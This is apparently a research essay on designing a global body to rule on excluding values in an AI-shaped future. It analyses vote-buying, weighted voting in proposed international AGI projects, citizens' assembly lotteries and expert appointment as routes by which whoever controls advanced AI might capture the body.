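There are other reasons for caution. A handful of Caribbean islands, including Antigua, Dominica and Grenada, account for much of the Japanese result. Many countries joined Japan's side in the last three years of the voting data, so the data show what happened two years later for only a few of them. When Dippel measured aid in proportional terms instead of dollars, one of his comparisons no longer showed a clear effect. He also does not show that any country would have voted differently without the money. Still, the timing fits payment for votes better than most other explanations. This aid also followed how countries voted and not merely whether they had a seat, unlike the extra aid that goes to temporary members of the UN Security Council.

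Japan had reasons to pay for votes even though its side never came close to ending the moratorium. Dippel points out that a simple majority was enough for lesser victories, and in 2006 the Commission narrowly passed a declaration sympathetic to whaling. Japan may also have wanted votes to block new ocean sanctuaries. The Convention required three-quarters of the vote to create a sanctuary, as it did to end the moratorium, so just over a quarter of the members could stop one. Recruits could therefore help Japan long before its side had enough votes to pass anything.

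Japan also proposed a secret ballot at every annual meeting from 2001 to 2006, even though secrecy makes it harder for a buyer to check that a vote was cast as agreed. Polling suggested that the public in most pro-whaling countries did not support whaling, so secrecy would have protected their governments from their own voters. A secret ballot on the body could likewise protect a bribed member from voters at home.

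#### What the smallest states would cost

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a controller could win any state's vote by paying $18 a year for each inhabitant. Tuvalu's vote would cost less than $170,000 a year. The 65 least populous UN members, which have 78 million inhabitants in total, could block every exclusion under a two-thirds rule, and their votes would cost about $1.4 billion a year. If an AI company took in $50 billion a year, about ten days' revenue would pay for a year of control over what the body can exclude.

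At the same rate, the cheapest blocking minority would cost about $15 billion a year under square-root weights and about $50 billion under population weights.

These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The $18 is in dollars of twenty years ago, and it comes mostly from islands with around 100,000 people and from votes on an issue that few of their citizens cared about. A government might demand much more to help decide which values get a share of other galaxies, but a company that size could still afford ten times the price.

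The comparison between the rules is shakier, because it assumes that the price of a vote grows with population. A controller might only have to win over heads of government. Population weighting then looks worse, because the controller would need two leaders, India's and China's, instead of the 65 needed with equal seats. Those two would be very hard to buy, but China's leader might be the controller.

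### Votes by contribution and "Intelsat for AGI"

A country that leads the world in AI may refuse to join a body that gives Tuvalu an equal vote. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by Forethought, gives the precedent of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. It did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. Powerful states are more comfortable in organisations where votes depend on financial contributions. At the International Monetary Fund, changes to the rules need 85 percent of the votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block them alone.

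Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network, was an unusually successful example of contribution weighting. Its members voted in proportion to how much they used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that COMSAT, a company the US government had created for the purpose, managed it for the first 15 years. Under the early rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some European governments had to agree. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could reach without any European votes, so Europe could delay a decision but not block it.

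MacAskill adapts the model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note whose details he expects to be wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. They would have a monopoly on training frontier models, and votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Good standing would mainly require a country to have stopped training its own frontier models. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

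Most decisions would require a simple majority. Major ones would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which values to train the AI to follow, whether to release model weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The decision on a country's standing is the closest the plan comes to an exclusion ruling, because members would stop all AI-related trade with a country that lost its standing.

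| Group | Share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass and block | Can block |
| All nine founders | 67% | Can pass and block | Can pass and block |
| Four founders without the United States | Under 15% | Neither | Can block |
| Everyone except the founders | 33% | Neither | Neither |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Neither | Can block |

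The United States alone controls ordinary decisions, with a Banzhaf index of 1 to everyone else's 0. Major decisions require a two-thirds majority, and the nine founders together hold 67 percent of the vote. If all nine agreed, they could settle the most important questions about AI even if every other country objected.

The United States could not pass a major decision alone, and any four of the other founders could block one. That check depends on the rule about founders, which is in MacAskill's proposal but missing from the draft treaty at the end of his note. Under the draft treaty, the United States would need only 14.7 more points, from any other members, to pass a major decision.

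#### Shares without votes

The shares that companies and individuals buy could also change the balance, depending on how the organisation counts votes. If it leaves these non-voting shares out of the total, and they make up c points of the equity, the American share of the vote is 52/(100 − c). That is 58 percent if they buy 10 points, and exactly two-thirds if they buy 22 of the 23 points on sale. With two-thirds, the United States would meet the voting requirement for a major decision without any other country, and only the rule about founders could prevent it from making the decision alone.

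The organisation could instead keep counting votes out of 100. The United States would stay at 52 percent, but each point a company bought would work as a permanent vote against every major decision. If companies bought all 23 points, countries would have 77 left, and any group of them with more than 10.3 could block a major decision. MacAskill's note leaves open which count applies. The plan also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members' part of the 10 percent may carry no votes either. That would raise the American share further if only voting shares count.

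#### If the body copied the plan

MacAskill designed these rules for building AI, and nobody has proposed them for rulings on values. If the body adopted them with the United States as the controller, the United States could block any exclusion of its own values without help. To force an exclusion, it would need the support of five other founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. Those founders are all American allies, and some might by then rely on American AI for their defence, so winning the support of five may not be hard.

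MacAskill admits that the plan is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. He defends it by arguing that the most likely alternative is the United States deciding alone, and that the United States would not accept less influence than the plan gives it. He wants the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating so they can bargain harder. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need.

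Besides votes, he proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and encrypting the model weights so that unlocking them requires two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make a ruling harder to defy, which changing the membership would hardly do. The body would probably gain more from copying them than from cutting the United States' share of the votes by a few points.

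The timing is less reassuring. The draft treaty is interim, and its members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. By then the other founders might have little left to bargain with. American dominance of the original Intelsat faded as other countries grew more powerful, and countries that disliked the arrangement could launch their own satellites. A country that objected to a monopoly on advanced AI might have no such alternative.

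### Double majorities, chambers and caps

Dippel concludes that one vote per state may be a bad rule for international agreements, and suggests requiring a double majority. The Council of the European Union already does this. Most of its decisions need the support of at least 55 percent of member governments (72 percent in some cases), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

For the UN's members, the same rule would require 107 states with 65 percent of the people. The 107 least populous states have less than 5 percent of humanity, so a controller could no longer force an exclusion by buying small states' votes. The most populous states could not force one alone either, because there are too few of them.

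A double majority does much less to stop a controller from blocking an exclusion, because the controller only has to defeat one of the two conditions and can choose the easier one. It could buy the 87 least populous states, which at $18 per inhabitant would cost about $3.6 billion a year, or it could win over states with just over 35 percent of the population, almost exactly the combined share of India and China. To keep a few populous states from blocking decisions, the EU requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. The body could do the same, perhaps with a higher number.

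The same idea can be extended by dividing a body into chambers. The council of the International Seabed Authority groups its members by their interests in deep-sea mining. A decision normally needs two-thirds of the whole council and a majority in each chamber, and decisions on sharing the benefits of mining must be unanimous. The body could group its members by their interests in AI, putting countries that develop it in one chamber and countries that depend on it in another. The developers could then not impose an exclusion on everyone else by outvoting them.

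But chambers also make it easier to block an exclusion. If a body of fifteen sits in three chambers of five, and each chamber has to agree by majority, three members of one chamber can stop an exclusion, whereas a ten-vote rule would require six. A controller that already had three allies in one chamber would have a veto from the first day. Chambers therefore suit a designer who mainly fears that the controller will get a rival's values excluded, but are a poor choice for one who mainly fears that it will protect its own.

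If votes are weighted by contribution, the simplest way to limit any one country's power is to cap its share. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell their shares worldwide. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 percent for any one country. If the body capped each country at 20 percent of the votes, no country could block a two-thirds vote alone, but two countries at the cap could.

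To do that job, Bostrom's cap would have to include the country that hosts the company and apply to votes instead of shares. He describes it as a limit on foreign buyers, so it would not clearly restrain the host, which is the most likely controller. His example also has classes of shares with very different voting rights: 1 vote for a class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. If 1 percent of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the class C owners would cast 91 percent of the votes. Even with both changes, the cap would not cover the votes of governments that depend on the controller's AI for their defence.

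Even in Bostrom's version, influence would follow wealth, and people in poor countries would have very little of it. He replies that a project owned by the US government would shut out 95.8 percent of humanity, and that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor. This is a reasonable defence of the model for a company that builds AI, but a weaker one for a body that decides whose values survive, since the people with the least money could lose the most. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the years before full superintelligence and expects that governance may have to change fundamentally afterwards.

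## Choosing members by lottery

A lottery can give a farmer in a poor country a vote without asking her government or charging her for it. The people drawn hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Such groups, called citizens' assemblies, have already dealt with divisive moral questions. Ireland held assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, and constitutional changes followed.

The main advantage of a lottery is that nobody appoints the members, so whoever controls advanced AI has no shortlist to skew. Organisers have tried a worldwide lottery twice. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought 100 people together online in 2021, and the Global Citizens' Assembly convened 105 in early 2026 to discuss food and climate. Neither assembly had binding power or considered anything like excluding a value, so they are better evidence about how to run a world lottery than about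 how its members would rule.

### How the 2026 assembly chose its members

The Global Citizens' Assembly drew places first, because there is no register of the world's people to draw names from. In September 2025, according to its publication *The Civic Assembly*, an algorithm picked random points on the world map, using NASA data to make points more likely to land where more people live. The organisers capped the number of points per country and per UN region, required at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured the countries most vulnerable to climate change. German assemblies use a similar method, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

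From September to December, regional teams looked for a trusted community organisation near each point to act as host. Each host found five to ten possible members, which implies a pool of 525 to 1,050 people. In January a second algorithm picked one person per point, so that the 105 members together resembled humanity in gender, age, education and some other characteristics.

The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March. They worked in groups arranged by time zone, each with a facilitator and a note-taker. Hosts helped with translation and practical matters. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members were paid for their time.

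### Where someone could steer the result

Only the two draws are random. People make choices at every other stage, and they also write the rules for the draws.

| Stage | Who decides | How they could tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | Whoever sets the caps and extra weights | Move seats from one region to another |
| Finding hosts | Regional teams | Choose organisations that share a view |
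| Finding candidates | Hosts | Approach friends, or avoid critics |
| Second draw | Whoever writes the quotas | Decide which traits count |
| Briefing | Organisers, their advisers and possibly funders | Choose the question, the experts and the options |
| Sessions | Facilitators and translators | Steer the discussion or soften what someone said |
| Recommendations | Whoever drafts them | Choose the wording members vote on |

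The hosts are probably the weakest point. In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the 2021 assembly, which used nearly the same method with 100 points and a pool of 675 people. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but in interviews some members said they had met their host in a language course or worked with them in a civil society organisation, and others called the host a friend.

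The hosts had understandable reasons. Many were short of time, and pandemic lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors. One host in a Latin American city thought recruiting strangers in the street was too dangerous. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach random people about a political event.

A controller could exploit the same weakness. If a panel of 105 needs 70 votes to pass an exclusion, 36 members can block one. A controller that had won over the hosts at 36 points could have them put forward only friendly candidates, which would give it a blocking minority even if the second draw were fair. To prevent this, the organisers could give each point two unconnected hosts, or have someone from another region phone a sample of residents to check how the host found people.

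Funders have less direct influence, but they can affect what members hear. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* lists six funders for 2026: the European Climate Foundation, the Quadrature Climate Foundation, the Climate Emergency Collaboration Group, the Global Challenges Foundation, Porticus and the Wellcome Trust. The eight specialists who guided the framing and the knowledge base included a strategist from the agrochemical company Bayer, a former brand director of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the coordinator of the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa. These people would disagree about a lot, which is some protection against a one-sided briefing.

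The 2021 assembly shows how much a briefing can unintentionally narrow a debate. A committee of nine experts chose to focus on what the world could do within five years, which pushed aside more radical ideas such as "degrowth". Curato and colleagues think this may be why hardly any members criticised capitalism in the discussions they analysed. They also found no climate denial in those discussions, although 32 of the 100 members had said when they joined that climate change was not a global crisis. Some of those members may have changed their minds or never held a firm view. But a body ruling on values could likewise seat people who sympathise with a creed and never hear anyone defend it.

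DemocracyNext's *before the assembly*, part of a guide for organisers, recommends disclosing who pays and how the selection works, and giving members the final say over the wording of their recommendations. This would address the problem in the last row of the table. Disclosure also helps with the problems in the other rows, but only if someone independent has the time and access to check.

### Quotas and equal chances

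In most national assemblies, the organisers invite a large random sample and choose members from those who accept. Some groups accept much more often than others. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proposes estimating each volunteer's probability of accepting and correcting for it. If graduates accept 4 percent of the time and everyone else 1 percent, a graduate in the pool should have a quarter of a non-graduate's chance of a seat, so that everyone in the population has about the same chance.

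Organisers also set quotas, such as 50 women in a panel of 100, which make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of 20, 90 of them are graduates, and the quotas require ten graduates and ten non-graduates. Every non-graduate gets a seat, while each graduate has a 10 in 90 chance, or about 11 percent.

Flanigan and colleagues published a general method in *Nature* in 2021 that organisers now use widely. It gives each panel that meets the quotas a probability of being drawn, and a volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. The method sets these probabilities so that volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow. One version, called leximin, makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

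#### Volunteers who lie

Quotas also reward lying. In the example, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance of selection from 11 percent to 10/11, or 91 percent. If ten graduates do this, 20 people compete for the ten non-graduate seats, and the liars would take half of them on average.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that leximin is especially vulnerable. It raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who guesses which rare combination of traits the panel needs can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat. The opposite rule, minimax, makes the largest chance as small as possible. It discourages lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. They propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

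max(π)/avg(π) + γ · avg(π)/min(π),

where π is the list of volunteers' chances and γ sets how much the low ones matter. With γ = 1, a perfectly equal lottery scores 2, and the example above scores 1/0.2 + 0.2/0.11, or 6.8. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did nearly as well as leximin on the lowest chances and nearly as well as minimax on the highest.

Baharav and Flanigan also prove that if a pool of n volunteers includes many people of each type, c liars can raise any one member's chance of selection by at most an amount on the order of √c/n. For a fixed number of liars, doubling the pool therefore roughly halves this limit.

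Organisers can check somebody's age against a document, but they can't check whether a person sincerely holds a creed. A controller could send recruits who claim to belong to a rival tradition, take the seats set aside for it and defend it badly. This matters more for the body than for an assembly on food. The quotas should therefore use traits that organisers can verify, even though the body rules on beliefs.

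#### Making the draw unpredictable

Many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of selection. The older algorithms choose among only a few possible panels, so some pairs of volunteers may always serve together or never do. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a lottery that is as random as the quotas allow. The basic method is equivalent to drawing 105 names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel meets them. Doing that literally would take far too long, but a faster algorithm in the paper worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

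The result leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. It may also help traditions that nobody thought to write a quota for. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than those from the older algorithms to satisfy the removed quotas by chance.

Organisers can hold the draw in public. In the procedure Baharav and Flanigan describe, the organisers publish an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and pick one in a live lottery. Anyone can count how many panels include a given volunteer. Someone controlling the process would find it hard to rig that draw in secret, but the public can't tell from the list how the volunteers got into the pool.

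### What chance does to a panel of 105

A random panel is only roughly representative. If a tradition makes up a share s of humanity, the chance that none of its members sits on a panel of 105 is (1 − s)¹⁰⁵. For a tradition with 1 percent of humanity, about 84 million people, the chance is 34.8 percent. For one with 0.2 percent, roughly the number of Mormons or of Jews, it is 81.0 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of the smaller tradition, the panel would need about 1,500 seats.

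*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) suggests that a permanent assembly could represent small groups across a sequence of panels instead of on every one. Organisers could plan for this rather than rely on pure chance, which would leave the smaller tradition off ten panels in a row 12 percent of the time. However, a seat on a later panel would do little for a tradition that an earlier panel had permanently excluded.

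Another idea, from *Federated Assemblies* (2024), is for people to sign up to assemblies of their choice, which then join to form larger ones, up to a global assembly. A small tradition could organise its own assembly and have a part in the global one. But anyone able to recruit or impersonate enough people could set up assemblies too, so the body would need a reliable way to check who is a real person.

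The same arithmetic gives the chance that a panel would pass an exclusion by luck. If a share p of humanity favours the exclusion and the panel is a simple random sample, the chance of at least 70 votes out of 105 is the sum, for j from 70 to 105, of C(105, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁵⁻ʲ, where C(105, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 105.

| Share of humanity in favour | Chance that at least 70 of 105 are in favour |
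|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% (about 1 in 2,400) |
| 60% | 9.7% |
| 65% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 98% |

A two-thirds rule protects a creed well when humanity is evenly split on excluding it, but much less when 60 or 65 percent are in favour. The outcome would then depend heavily on who was drawn. A bigger panel would reduce the role of luck. With 1,000 members and 60 percent of humanity in favour, the chance of a two-thirds vote for exclusion is below 1 in 100,000. Quotas might also help if people's views on the exclusion correlated with their age, sex or education.

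*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members chosen by lottery often drop out on or around the first day, which can make a panel too small or less representative. The outcome could then depend on how the rules treat absences. If 15 of the 105 members left and an exclusion still needed 70 votes, its supporters would need 78 percent of those remaining. If an exclusion needed two-thirds of those present, 60 votes would be enough. A controller could therefore gain by persuading or frightening some members into going home, unless the organisers drew substitutes in advance.

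### Between the draw and the vote

De Azevedo and Gölz mention the traditional argument that random selection makes members hard to bribe, because no one can predict who they will be. A controller could get around this by promising every candidate a payment if they are drawn and vote its way. It would pay only panel members, but it would have to approach many more people, any of whom might report it.

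Suppose a controller wants to bribe 36 panel members, and each person it approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting the offer. If it waits until the panel is known, it has to approach only those 36, and there is a 70 percent chance that nobody reports it. If it has to start before the draw, when one candidate in ten will get a seat, it needs to approach 360 people, and that chance falls to 3 percent. The lottery is therefore an obstacle to bribery until the names come out. In 2026 about ten weeks passed between the second draw and the last session.

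Ordinary people chosen by lottery could be much cheaper to bribe than governments. Paying 36 members a million dollars each would cost the controller $36 million, far less than the estimated $1.4 billion a year for a blocking minority of small states. The organisers could keep members' names secret until after the vote, but the hosts would still know them.

Members' exposure to threats depends on where they live. In 2021 China and India each had 18 of the 100 points, and the United States had 5. Without caps on seats per country, the largest countries would have about the same weight as under population-weighted votes, although their members, unlike delegates, would have no instructions to vote as a bloc. But if the controller were the Chinese government, its police could reach about half the members needed for a blocking minority. Caps would reduce that share, but they would also give people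 in the largest countries a less than equal chance of being chosen.

#### Changing the public's mind

A lottery does not stop a controller from changing what the population believes before the draw. If support for an exclusion rose from 60 to 65 percent of humanity, its chance of passing would rise from about 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, and at 70 percent it would be 8 in 10. The AI persuasion experiments found average shifts larger than five points, although they measured how strongly people agreed, not how many would vote yes.

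Persuasion during the sessions could have an even larger effect. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal food production moved by 29 points as members deliberated. All 22 of the assembly's recommendations passed with at least 85 percent support. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article and works for the Iswe Foundation, which convened the assembly, thinks people reach these conclusions on their own when they have time and evidence.

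That may be right, but nobody ran a second panel with a different briefing, so we can't separate the force of the arguments from the choice of materials. If an exclusion began with the support of half the panel and gained 29 points, it would have about 83 votes, far more than it needs. Who writes the briefing could affect the result much more than the luck of the draw. When a panel considers excluding a creed, the creed's defenders should write part of the briefing and question the other side's witnesses. The organisers could also give each half of the panel a separately prepared briefing and see whether the two halves reach the same view.

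### Whether ordinary people could do it

Many people doubt that members without special knowledge could decide something this difficult. The 2021 assembly is a fairly hard test of this, since about a third of its members had never attended school or had left before age 12, and most worked through translators. Members reported in surveys and interviews that they understood climate change better afterwards and felt more confident discussing it. National assemblies have also produced recommendations that governments could use. Wilson notes that France's climate assembly made 149 proposals, several of which are now law.

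But feeling better informed doesn't mean judging well, and the 2021 members were better at learning than at arguing. Many described the assembly to Curato and colleagues as a classroom and saw the facilitators as teachers, and some facilitators did offer their own interpretations of the evidence. Most expert testimony came in recorded videos, and members could question experts in only one plenary session. Curato and colleagues interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, so others may have been more assertive.

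Members of the body would need the habit that this format discouraged. In the case of the digital servants, they would have to hear specialists disagree about whether a mind designed to enjoy serving can be wronged, and then decide whom to believe. A panel that treats experts as teachers would probably adopt the view of whoever chose the experts. Curato and colleagues recommend training members to deliberate and keeping experts available in the small groups to answer questions. The body could go further and let members call their own witnesses.

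### Who answers for the ruling

Voters cannot remove members chosen by lottery, and those members go home long before anyone can judge the results. But they also have no campaign donors and no career to protect, so a controller has fewer ways to reward them openly. Assemblies can also leave the final decision to others. In Ireland the constitution could change only by referendum, so the public decided. A worldwide referendum on each exclusion would restore some accountability, but it would also give a controller skilled at mass persuasion another opportunity to influence the ruling, and a small creed would have little chance of winning. A second panel could confirm the ruling instead.

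So far, world assemblies have had the opposite problem, because governments could ignore them. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to the People's Declaration that the 2021 assembly presented at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised the assembly, but neither the summit nor any government formally endorsed the declaration. Before the sessions, about 70 percent of members who answered a survey expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference. After the summit, slightly over half did.

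Conway-Lamb and colleagues attribute part of this to the organisers' wish to stay independent. The organisers did not actively seek the UN climate body's formal endorsement because they feared that powerful institutions would take over the assembly. They also debated steering members towards the topics of fossil fuels and coal, which they expected to matter at the summit, but decided against it. The timing was also a problem, because the declaration came out on the summit's first day, after much of the negotiating was over.

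The 2026 organisers worked more closely with a government. Their assembly supported Brazil's effort to bring citizens into the UN climate talks, and Brazil belongs to the coalition that endorsed the process. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers shared the recommendations with policymakers and others during London Climate Action Week in June 2026. It is too early to know whether governments will act on them.

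The body would face a harder version of the same choice. If the panel were independent of every government, it could issue an exclusion that nobody enforced. If it depended on the controller for enforcement, the controller would want a say in the question the panel is asked and the briefing it receives. The best chance of avoiding both problems is probably for many governments to commit, before the draw, to enforcing the result, while none of them knows who will sit on the panel and the controller still needs something from them.

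## Appointing experts

People chosen by lottery tend to rely on the experts who brief them, so a designer might prefer to seat the experts instead. Experts would need less briefing and would be harder for a controller's AI to mislead about facts. But an exclusion ruling is a judgment about values, and perhaps nobody is an expert on those. Somebody also has to appoint the experts, so the controller regains the power to choose the shortlist, which a lottery removes.

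### Whether anyone is an expert on abhorrent values

The case for appointing moral experts is their knowledge and practice. A scholar of religion can explain what a creed's texts demand, how its followers live, and whether an alarming doctrine is central to the creed or one that most followers ignore. But the people who know a small creed best are often its members or former members, who tend to have a stake in the ruling.

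Philosophers practise finding the weak step in an argument. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training in philosophy makes moral judgments more stable. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases swayed philosophers about as much as other people. In 2015 they gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

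Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, somebody saves five people by switching a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping them there through a trapdoor. Participants rated the switch 3.2 on average when they read it first, but 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping. Among the ethics professors, 26 percent gave both cases the same rating when the switch came first, and 56 percent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

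The wording of a case mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble. When they were described by how many would die, 79 percent did, though the outcomes were the same. Among the other participants, the share rose from 43 to 83 percent.

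Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long over the trolley cases but were swayed just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

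A panel that hears evidence for weeks might do better than people who spend a minute or two on an invented case. Philosophers also discuss trolley problems because people feel torn about them. The order of cases would probably matter little for the torturers' creed, which nearly everyone would exclude anyway, but it could matter a great deal for the digital servants. In the experiment, ratings of the milder case moved a full point towards those of the harsher one, while ratings of the harsher cases moved by half a point or less. A controller that wanted the servants' makers excluded would therefore try to schedule the torturers first.

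Philosophers' principles were somewhat steadier than their verdicts. In 2015, unlike in 2012, the order of the cases made no clear difference to how many philosophers accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. But their views on a second principle, about harming people face to face, shifted with the cases they had read. These results modestly support writing the grounds for exclusion before any case arrives.

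Experts know more than other people, but little evidence suggests that their verdicts are more stable. They are better suited to answering questions such as what a creed requires or whether a servant mind can suffer than to casting the final vote.

Experts also disagree with one another, which makes the power to appoint them very valuable. About 60 percent of the philosophers in the 2015 study accepted the principle about killing as a means. An appointer choosing from 500 qualified people split in that proportion could fill a panel of fifteen entirely from either side.

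### Who chooses the experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a recent example of appointing experts to a world body. It writes reports and cannot make rulings, but its members went through most of the steps that members of a body ruling on excluded values would. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

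More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025 to join the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN's telecommunications agency, its cultural agency UNESCO and its office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

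The reviewers and the Secretary-General made the important choices before that vote. They picked about one applicant in 65, and governments then voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine complained that the Russian nominee had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, but it could not vote on him alone, and he got his seat. The Inquirer reported that an American official objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel.

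The caps are also weaker than they look. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members with primary posts at big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists these staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce under France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy. Two other members count as American. If the US government had enough leverage over its companies, it might therefore have some influence over six of the 40 members, despite the cap of two per nationality.

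Donors can also gain influence over a panel by funding it. The General Assembly's resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and requires the panel's donors to be public. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) notes that the panel's first report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests. The paper says that this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed.

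#### One office behind every seat

Iran's Guardian Council is a much worse case, because it excludes people and the Supreme Leader has direct or indirect power over all its appointments. Under the 1979 constitution, he appoints six of its twelve members, who are clerics. Parliament elects the other six, who are jurists, but only from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the Supreme Leader also appoints. The council decides who may run in presidential and parliamentary elections, and in 2021 it approved seven of the 592 people who had registered to run for president.

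Iran's Guardian Council screens candidates for the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader and can dismiss him. The council can therefore keep out the people most likely to replace the man who appoints it. A body that rules on excluded values could similarly protect the way it is appointed if its rulings took resources or influence from groups that might otherwise change it.

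Iran's parliament provides little independent check on appointments to the Guardian Council, because it can choose only among names that the Supreme Leader's appointee has approved, and its own members had to pass the council's screening. All twelve seats on the council trace back to the Supreme Leader, directly or through his appointee. A designer should trace each seat back to the person who can first reject a candidate, and count how many seats lead to the same source.

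#### Judges and the states that choose them

Spreading appointments among many governments prevents this, but it does not make members impartial. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence that the court's judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. It found weaker evidence that they favour states with a similar political system or culture, and little or no evidence that regional or military alignments matter. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the three judges who dissented on the main points came from the United States, Britain and Japan.

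Ma and Guo's later *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* also found that judges favoured their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre's *Decision Making on the World Court* (2025) examined split votes up to January 2023 and found that judges divide along similar lines to their home states in the UN General Assembly.

The European Court of Human Rights looks more impartial. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) analysed dissents there and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments. But Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own government when it was a party to the case.

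A judge may side with the government that appointed her because she already agreed with it, or because she needs its support for her next job. A single long term would help with the second problem but not the first. A designer should probably assume that the controller can count on any member it appoints, and limit how many it appoints.

### How many experts, and whether to name them

A controller can also try to buy experts whom someone else appointed. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) formally models how large a committee must be to make this unprofitable.

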